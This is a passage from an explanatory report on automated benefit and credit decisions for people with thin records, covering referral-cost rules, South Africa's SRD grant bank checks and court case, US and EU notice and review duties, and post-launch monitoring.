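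**Checks outside the model** are the most predictable, because ordinary code applies the same rule to every file. Yang and colleagues, for example, use a fixed value for a missing occupation. A lender could go further and require the model to list each deciding fact with the passage that supports it, or mark the fact "unknown". Code can then confirm that the passage is in the file and block a refusal if a deciding fact is unknown.

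The code also needs to distinguish "no late payments" from "no loans to check". Yang and colleagues' system marks each warning sign as present or absent, so someone who has never borrowed could look the same as someone who always paid on time. That would help the applicant, but the result would still rest on an assumption about a missing record.

These checks cover only the gaps that someone thought to list, so it makes sense to let the model suggest further questions. Extra steps add a little time. Richardson and colleagues' staged system took 4.7 seconds per application, compared with 1.6 for a single pass. It still failed to refer about one in six cases in which nobody could find the deciding fact.

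## Referring cases to people, and giving notice and appeal

Software that detects a gap in a file still needs a rule for when to pass the case to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for pattern-recognition machines in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Under this rule, the software refers a case when the loss from review is less than the expected loss from the best automatic action.

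### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a benefit agency estimates a 30 per cent chance that a claimant is ineligible. Wrongly stopping the payments does £500 of harm, wrongly continuing them costs £300, and a review costs £40. The expected cost is £350 (70% × £500) for stopping the payments and £90 (30% × £300) for continuing them. Continuing is the better automatic action, but a review costs less than either, so the agency should refer the case.

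If *p* is the chance of ineligibility, *H* the harm of a wrongful stop, *W* the cost of a wrongful payment and *r* the cost of a review, the agency should refer when

*r* < the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *H* and *p* × *W*

With these costs, that means referring everyone whose chance of ineligibility is between about 13 and 92 per cent.

| Chance of ineligibility | Cost of stopping | Cost of paying | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
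|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £475 | £15 | £40 | Pay |
| 30% | £350 | £90 | £40 | Review |
| 95% | £25 | £285 | £40 | Stop |

In the earlier example, about 34 per cent of people with no recorded return flight had emigrated, which calls for a review. Where many people came home by a route the data didn't cover, only 5 per cent of those with no recorded return had emigrated, and the agency should simply have kept paying.

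The answer depends heavily on the £500 cost assigned to a wrongful stop. An agency that counted only its own budget would set that cost at zero, and following the rule would then mean stopping everyone's payments. Someone responsible for the programme should therefore set the figure and write down the reasons.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they make the wrong decision in 10 per cent of these cases, whether or not the claimant is eligible, their mistakes add £44 to the £40, and a review is barely cheaper than paying. Above about 11 per cent, a review costs more than paying. A reviewer who sees only the data that the software saw could easily make that many mistakes, so most of the value of a review comes from new evidence.

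Thin records also make the estimate of *p* less informative, since it may be little more than a group average. If most people with no recent doctor's visits are healthy, the county's software could estimate Norma's chance of needing home help at 4 per cent and refuse her without a review. A county can guard against this by referring any case that is missing a potentially decisive fact, whatever the probability. If a phone call would supply the fact, the county should make the call first.

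### What happens while people wait

Suppose the benefit is worth £25 a week. If the agency suspends it during the review, an eligible claimant loses £25 for each week of waiting, so the expected cost rises by £17.50 a week (70% × £25). After three weeks, the expected cost of the review exceeds the £90 expected cost of paying without one. If the agency keeps paying, the expected loss is £7.50 a week, and the review remains worthwhile for more than six weeks. This is a good reason to keep paying existing claimants, as HMRC now does for the first month. For new applicants, who have no payment to continue, an agency can set a deadline after which it starts paying if it hasn't decided.

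An agency that refers 2,000 cases a month but can review only 1,500 will have 3,000 people waiting after six months, and someone who joins the queue then will wait two months. If thin records trigger most referrals, most of the people waiting will have thin records. The agency can stop the queue from growing by hiring more reviewers or referring fewer cases.

### How referral can widen gaps between groups

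Referring uncertain cases to people usually makes the remaining automatic decisions more accurate on average, but some groups may not benefit. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five image and text datasets. As more of the lowest-confidence cases were set aside, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose, but existing gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy for some groups fell.

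Referring a model's least confident decisions to people can widen the gap in error rates between groups if the model is often confident when it is wrong about one group. Suppose software decides 100 cases with full records and gets 10 wrong, and decides 100 with thin records and gets 20 wrong. The agency refers the 20 least confident decisions in each group. Among the full records, those 20 include 9 of the 10 errors, leaving 1 error in the other 80 decisions. Among the thin records, the software has treated missing data as a clear sign of low need, so most of its errors are confident ones. The 20 referrals catch only 2 errors, leaving 18 in the other 80 decisions. Among the decisions left to the software, the error rate falls from 10 to about 1 per cent for people with full records, but rises from 20 to 22.5 per cent for people with thin ones.

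Jones and colleagues also trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any cases were set aside. Setting cases aside then improved accuracy for all groups. The datasets had nothing to do with welfare or credit, but the lesson for a buyer is that they should measure errors among the cases the software still decides, separately for thin and full records, and repair a large gap before relying on referral.

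### South Africa's monthly checks

Almost nobody gets a human review under South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 as pandemic relief for adults aged 18 to 59. It pays R370 a month to people with less than R624 a month to live on. About 8 million people receive it, and the government has extended it until March 2028 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

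People can apply for other South African grants at an office, but they must apply for this one online. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, point out that the form is only in English, although English is the main language in fewer than 9 per cent of homes.

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then checks every applicant each month. It compares their details with government databases covering tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and other grants, and asks the banks whether more than R624 entered their account in the previous month. Brenton van Vrede, who manages grant operations at SASSA, told May in an interview for *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* that the agency turned to the banks because the public databases were out of date. Tax records could lag by 18 months, and he admitted that the databases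 had wrongly excluded many people.

Bank data are more recent, but even an accurate bank record is thin, because it shows how much money arrived and not what it was for. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, had received the grant since 2021. In January 2023 SASSA refused her because the bank check had found additional income. She told the High Court that the money was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

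Howson and colleagues surveyed 900 poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one of three months. By the respondents' own accounts of their income, about 76 per cent of them qualified in a given month. According to the researchers' slides on the survey, people who had failed the bank check explained 230 deposits, describing 119 as gifts or one-off help (some possibly from within the household), 51 as money they were holding for someone else, and only 31 as pay for work.

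The researchers have an interest in these figures because they work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which is suing the government over the grant. Respondents also had some reason to understate their income. The survey included only people who had missed a payment, so the 76 per cent is not an error rate for all applicants. The survey is still good evidence that the bank check often wrongly counts other money as income.

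Applicants who chose payment into their own bank account were less likely to be approved, presumably because the banks had deposits to report. But once approved, they were more likely to receive the money. The High Court recorded that 10 to 15 per cent of successful applicants went unpaid each month, so an auditor who counted only approvals would miss this large group.

### An appeal that repeats the check

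Applicants whom SASSA refuses have 90 days to appeal online. The rules forbid any evidence that was not in the original application, and the application form has no space to explain a deposit. An appeal therefore repeats the same checks on the same records, so Sibya could not have used one to show that her R1,000 was for a burial.

SASSA and its parent department disclosed that 98 per cent of 10 million appeals failed in 2023–24. Every appeal against a refusal based on a bank check failed between June and October 2022, the last period for which Howson and colleagues found detailed figures. John Mokoele, who directs social assistance appeals, attributed the failures to better checking. He told The Citizen that most appellants "now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results".

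The failure rate doesn't show whether the refusals were right, because a program that repeats a calculation on the same data will nearly always get the same answer, correct or not. To find out, SASSA would have to let people explain their deposits and check some of the explanations.

SASSA has said that no refusal is permanent and that it calls clients in to explain their income, according to Context. But a helpline manager told the same outlet that when people visit an office, staff send them back to the online system.

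The system has a status called "referred", which usually means that SASSA suspects fraud. The applicant then has to pass another automated check, a face check that they reach through a link in a text message. It requires a smartphone and a newer type of identity card. One man told the researchers that an office had advised him to get a bank card to resolve his referral, but he couldn't afford the journey back.

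#### The disputed error rate

No one has published a reliable error rate for the current system. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the claimants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, argued in that court that database errors may wrongly exclude as many as 33 per cent of applicants, and that officials refuse 99 per cent of appeals. The claimants had given the High Court a similar figure of 35 per cent, from a 2021 report.

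The 33 per cent figure probably also dates from 2021, when researchers estimated that nearly all refusals, about a third of applications, were mistakes. That was before SASSA applied the bank check to everyone, so the real rate could now be higher or lower. SASSA could measure the share of wrongful refusals to within about two percentage points by phoning a random sample of 2,400 refused applicants and checking their circumstances.

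### The High Court judgment

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the claimants on most points. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud. But he found that the government had used the online-only rule and the automated checks to keep the number of recipients down. He relied partly on the government's own figures. The government accepted that more than 18.3 million people had insufficient means but had budgeted for 10.5 million.

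His order included these changes:

- People may apply at SASSA's offices as well as online.
- "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that the person has a legal right to receive.
- The rules allowing the database checks and the bank check are invalid.
- People who appeal may submit new evidence.
- SASSA must find out why approved applicants go unpaid and produce a plan to pay them.
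- The government must plan to raise both the grant and the income limit, taking account of the cost of living.

Twala did not grant everything the claimants asked for. They had objected to the form's questions about gifts and other money received in the past month, but he found the questions legitimate. The answers can help show whether someone has an income, provided that SASSA doesn't treat every gift as income.

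### The state's case on appeal

The government appealed, which suspended the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons reported that officials were holding back a permanent income-support policy until the court ruled.

The state's strongest argument is about scale. Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and its parent department, told the judges that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with staff would cause "administrative paralysis", according to allAfrica's *South Africa*. He added that wrongly excluded people could get the databases corrected and appeal. The Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, argued that the bank and database checks prevent fraud and waste, and that courts should not direct how the government spends its money.

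The judges pressed both lawyers on the online-only rule. One asked why SASSA's offices could not help people who are too poor to buy a phone. Marcus pointed to self-help kiosks in the offices, but Brickhill replied that SASSA had only piloted them in some places. Brickhill also argued that SASSA could keep its online system and add an in-person option for the minority who can't apply online.

The state is right that staff can't review 15 million cases a month, but that is a better reason to automate the first decision than to disallow evidence on appeal. The state conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow.

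SASSA could also resolve many disputes without staff. It could ask applicants to label an unusual deposit as a loan, a gift or someone else's money, accept most of the answers, and check a random sample. The checks matter because some people would label their wages as gifts. Averaging deposits over three months would also help. Sibya's R1,000 would average about R333 a month if no other money arrived, well below the limit.

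The cost estimates given to the courts were mostly for a larger grant, so they don't show how much a fairer appeal would cost. In allAfrica's report of the hearing, Marcus put the cost of the wider changes at R93 billion to R139 billion a year. In Roberts's report, he put it at R93 billion to R109 billion. In the High Court, the state gave a separate estimate for a narrower definition of income. Twala's judgment describes this once as an increase of up to R60 billion a year and once as an increase *to* R60 billion. R60 billion would pay about 13.5 million people R370 a month for a year, so it seems more likely to be the total.

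Meanwhile, the bank checks are being extended to more people before the court has decided whether they are lawful. May obtained contracts under which six banks also check people on other grants, including those for children, older people and people with disabilities, every six months until July 2027. In *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the Institute for Economic Justice accuses the Treasury of using budget conditions to push SASSA into this extension while the appeal is pending.

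The Global Center on AI Governance joined the case as a friend of the court, an outside party that offers legal argument. Gaertner, in *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*, summarises the Center's concern that automated decisions without safeguards can discriminate against poor people. At the hearing, the Center's lawyer argued that each applicant needs individual reasons they can understand. SASSA's reason for 71 per cent of the refusals in the survey was "Alternative income source identified". Sibya cannot tell from this which deposit caused the problem or how to explain it.

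### Legal duties on notice and human review

American and European law give people more help than the South African rules, at least for credit. The table shows the main duties as of December 2026.

| Law | What the person gets | Limit for people with thin records |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | The specific main reasons for a refusal of credit, or notice of the right to ask for them | No right to a human review |
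| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Safeguards for important decisions made solely by automated means, usually including human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | May not apply if a person played a real part in the decision |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation and a human review when a lender assesses a borrower using automated processing of personal data | Covers only consumer credit |
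| EU AI Act | Human oversight of high-risk systems, and notice that an organisation is using one | These duties don't apply until December 2027 |

#### Credit notices in the United States

A lender must normally send a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an *adverse-action notice* with the main reasons or instructions for getting them. The regulation's sample form includes "no credit file" and "limited credit experience", so a lender can already use the notice to tell an applicant that a thin record was the problem.

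The notice may still be of little use to Norma. According to the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that eight months was too short or that a longer history elsewhere would have helped. If she left something out of her application, the lender can instead send a notice of incompleteness that names the missing information and gives her a reasonable time to supply it. This second notice is much more useful to someone with a thin record, but it covers only information that the lender asks for.

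The CFPB's July 2026 revision of Regulation B kept these notice duties, so Norma can still learn that she was denied the loan because she had no recent account. But the revision removed the provisions on discriminatory effects, so she has less chance of challenging the rule that made the lack of a recent account decisive.

These duties apply to credit, so they don't help her with the county's home-help ranking. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials to hold a hearing before ending someone's welfare payments. The ruling protects people who already receive a benefit more than applicants near the bottom of a list.

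#### Automated credit scoring in the European Union

The EU's highest court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. A person without a score is in a less certain legal position, because the bureau has produced nothing to contest. But if the lender's software refuses everyone without a score, that refusal is probably an automated decision by the lender.

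In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data. It suggested that the company could, for example, tell them how different data would have changed the result. Someone with a thin record might learn that another year of payments would have led to approval.

The Consumer Credit Directive goes further, because it also covers decisions that are only partly automated. Under national laws that EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, if a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower, the borrower can ask for an explanation, put their own case and have the lender review the decision. If Norma lived in Germany, she could use this review to point to her years of rent payments. The lender would have to consider her case again but could still refuse her.

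Under the AI Act, most credit scoring of individuals is high-risk, and so are systems that decide who gets public benefits. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of the duties for many such systems to 2 December 2027. Those duties will include checking for gaps in the data used to train and test a system. The check could reveal that a developer had data on too few older borrowers who pay in cash, but the rule is not meant to address missing information in one applicant's file.

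### Tucker's proposal to report missing data

Tucker wants the law to cover people for whom a system lacks the data to make a prediction. She proposes that audits identify these people and report missing results as well as biased ones. In the EU, human overseers would check for both. In the US, she would add exclusion to the harms listed in a Senate bill, the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act, which refers to bias and discrimination but not to people a system has no data on.

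Tucker also suggests that an applicant who asks about a credit decision should learn which missing data, such as a housing history, could have changed it. This would be more useful to Norma than the reason "limited credit experience", because it would tell her what to bring. Tucker expects the cost to be modest, which seems right for recording which data are missing. Working out whether those data would have changed the decision is harder, because nobody knows what Norma's rent history would have shown. A notice could more safely list the missing items that the lender would consider if she supplied them.

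Tucker acknowledges that she does not recommend what should happen once someone identifies an exclusion. A company could therefore comply by reporting every year that it had no result for 15 per cent of applicants, while continuing to refuse them. She also accepts that a firm might produce poor predictions to avoid reporting missing ones, but argues that a poor prediction at least gives an auditor something to examine. That is true for a large group, but a person who receives a poor prediction may be worse off than if their case had been referred.

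A reporting duty would work better with a duty to act. For example, a law could require an organisation that returns no result for someone to offer them another way to qualify within 30 days, and to report how many people used it and what happened to them. If auditors also compared errors for thin and full records, organisations would find it harder to comply by replacing missing results with guesses.

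### What to monitor after launch

An operator should count referrals separately for people with thin and full records, and note the reason for each one. A sudden fall in referrals may mean the data have improved, or that someone has narrowed the referral rule to clear a backlog. It also helps to count the cases in which reviewers obtained new evidence. If they rarely do, they are probably just approving the software's output.

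Waiting times should include cases that are still open. Suppose staff close 60 of 100 referrals after one week each, and the other 40 have been waiting for ten weeks. The average for closed cases is one week, which leaves out the longest waits. The operator should publish the number of people who have waited longer than the target, and how many of them are without payment.

The share of decisions overturned on appeal is hard to interpret on its own, as the South African figures show. An auditor can test the appeal process by taking 50 decisions known to be wrong and sending them through the ordinary appeal route, with the evidence a real applicant would have. If the appeal corrects only 10 of them, a low overturn rate does not show that the original decisions were sound.

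People who never appeal are the hardest group to count. In the South African survey, 84 per cent of applicants had appealed at least once, an unusually high share. Those who had not were more likely to have patchy internet access or to have applied on someone else's phone. One said he had heard that appealing changes nothing. A quarter of the respondents who had never received the grant had never applied for it, and about 70 per cent of these non-applicants were eligible in a given month.

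To find wrongful refusals among people who don't appeal, the operator has to review a random sample of their cases. For example, an operator that refuses 1,000 people with full records and 1,000 with thin ones could check 200 people from each group who didn't appeal.

| | Full records | Thin records |
|---|---|---|
| People refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who appealed | 300 | 100 |
| Refusals overturned | 60 | 40 |
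| Wrongful refusals in the sample of people who didn't appeal | 10% | 30% |
| Estimated wrongful refusals that nobody appealed | 70 | 270 |

Going by the appeal figures alone, the software appears to have made more mistakes about people with full records, by 60 to 40. With the sample included, the estimates are 130 mistakes about people with full records and 310 about people with thin ones.

The operator should also count people who try to appeal and can't finish. Norma wanted to contest her home-help ranking but could not get through the identity check, so she is missing from the county's appeal records. The county could find her in the identity service's log of failed attempts and call her.
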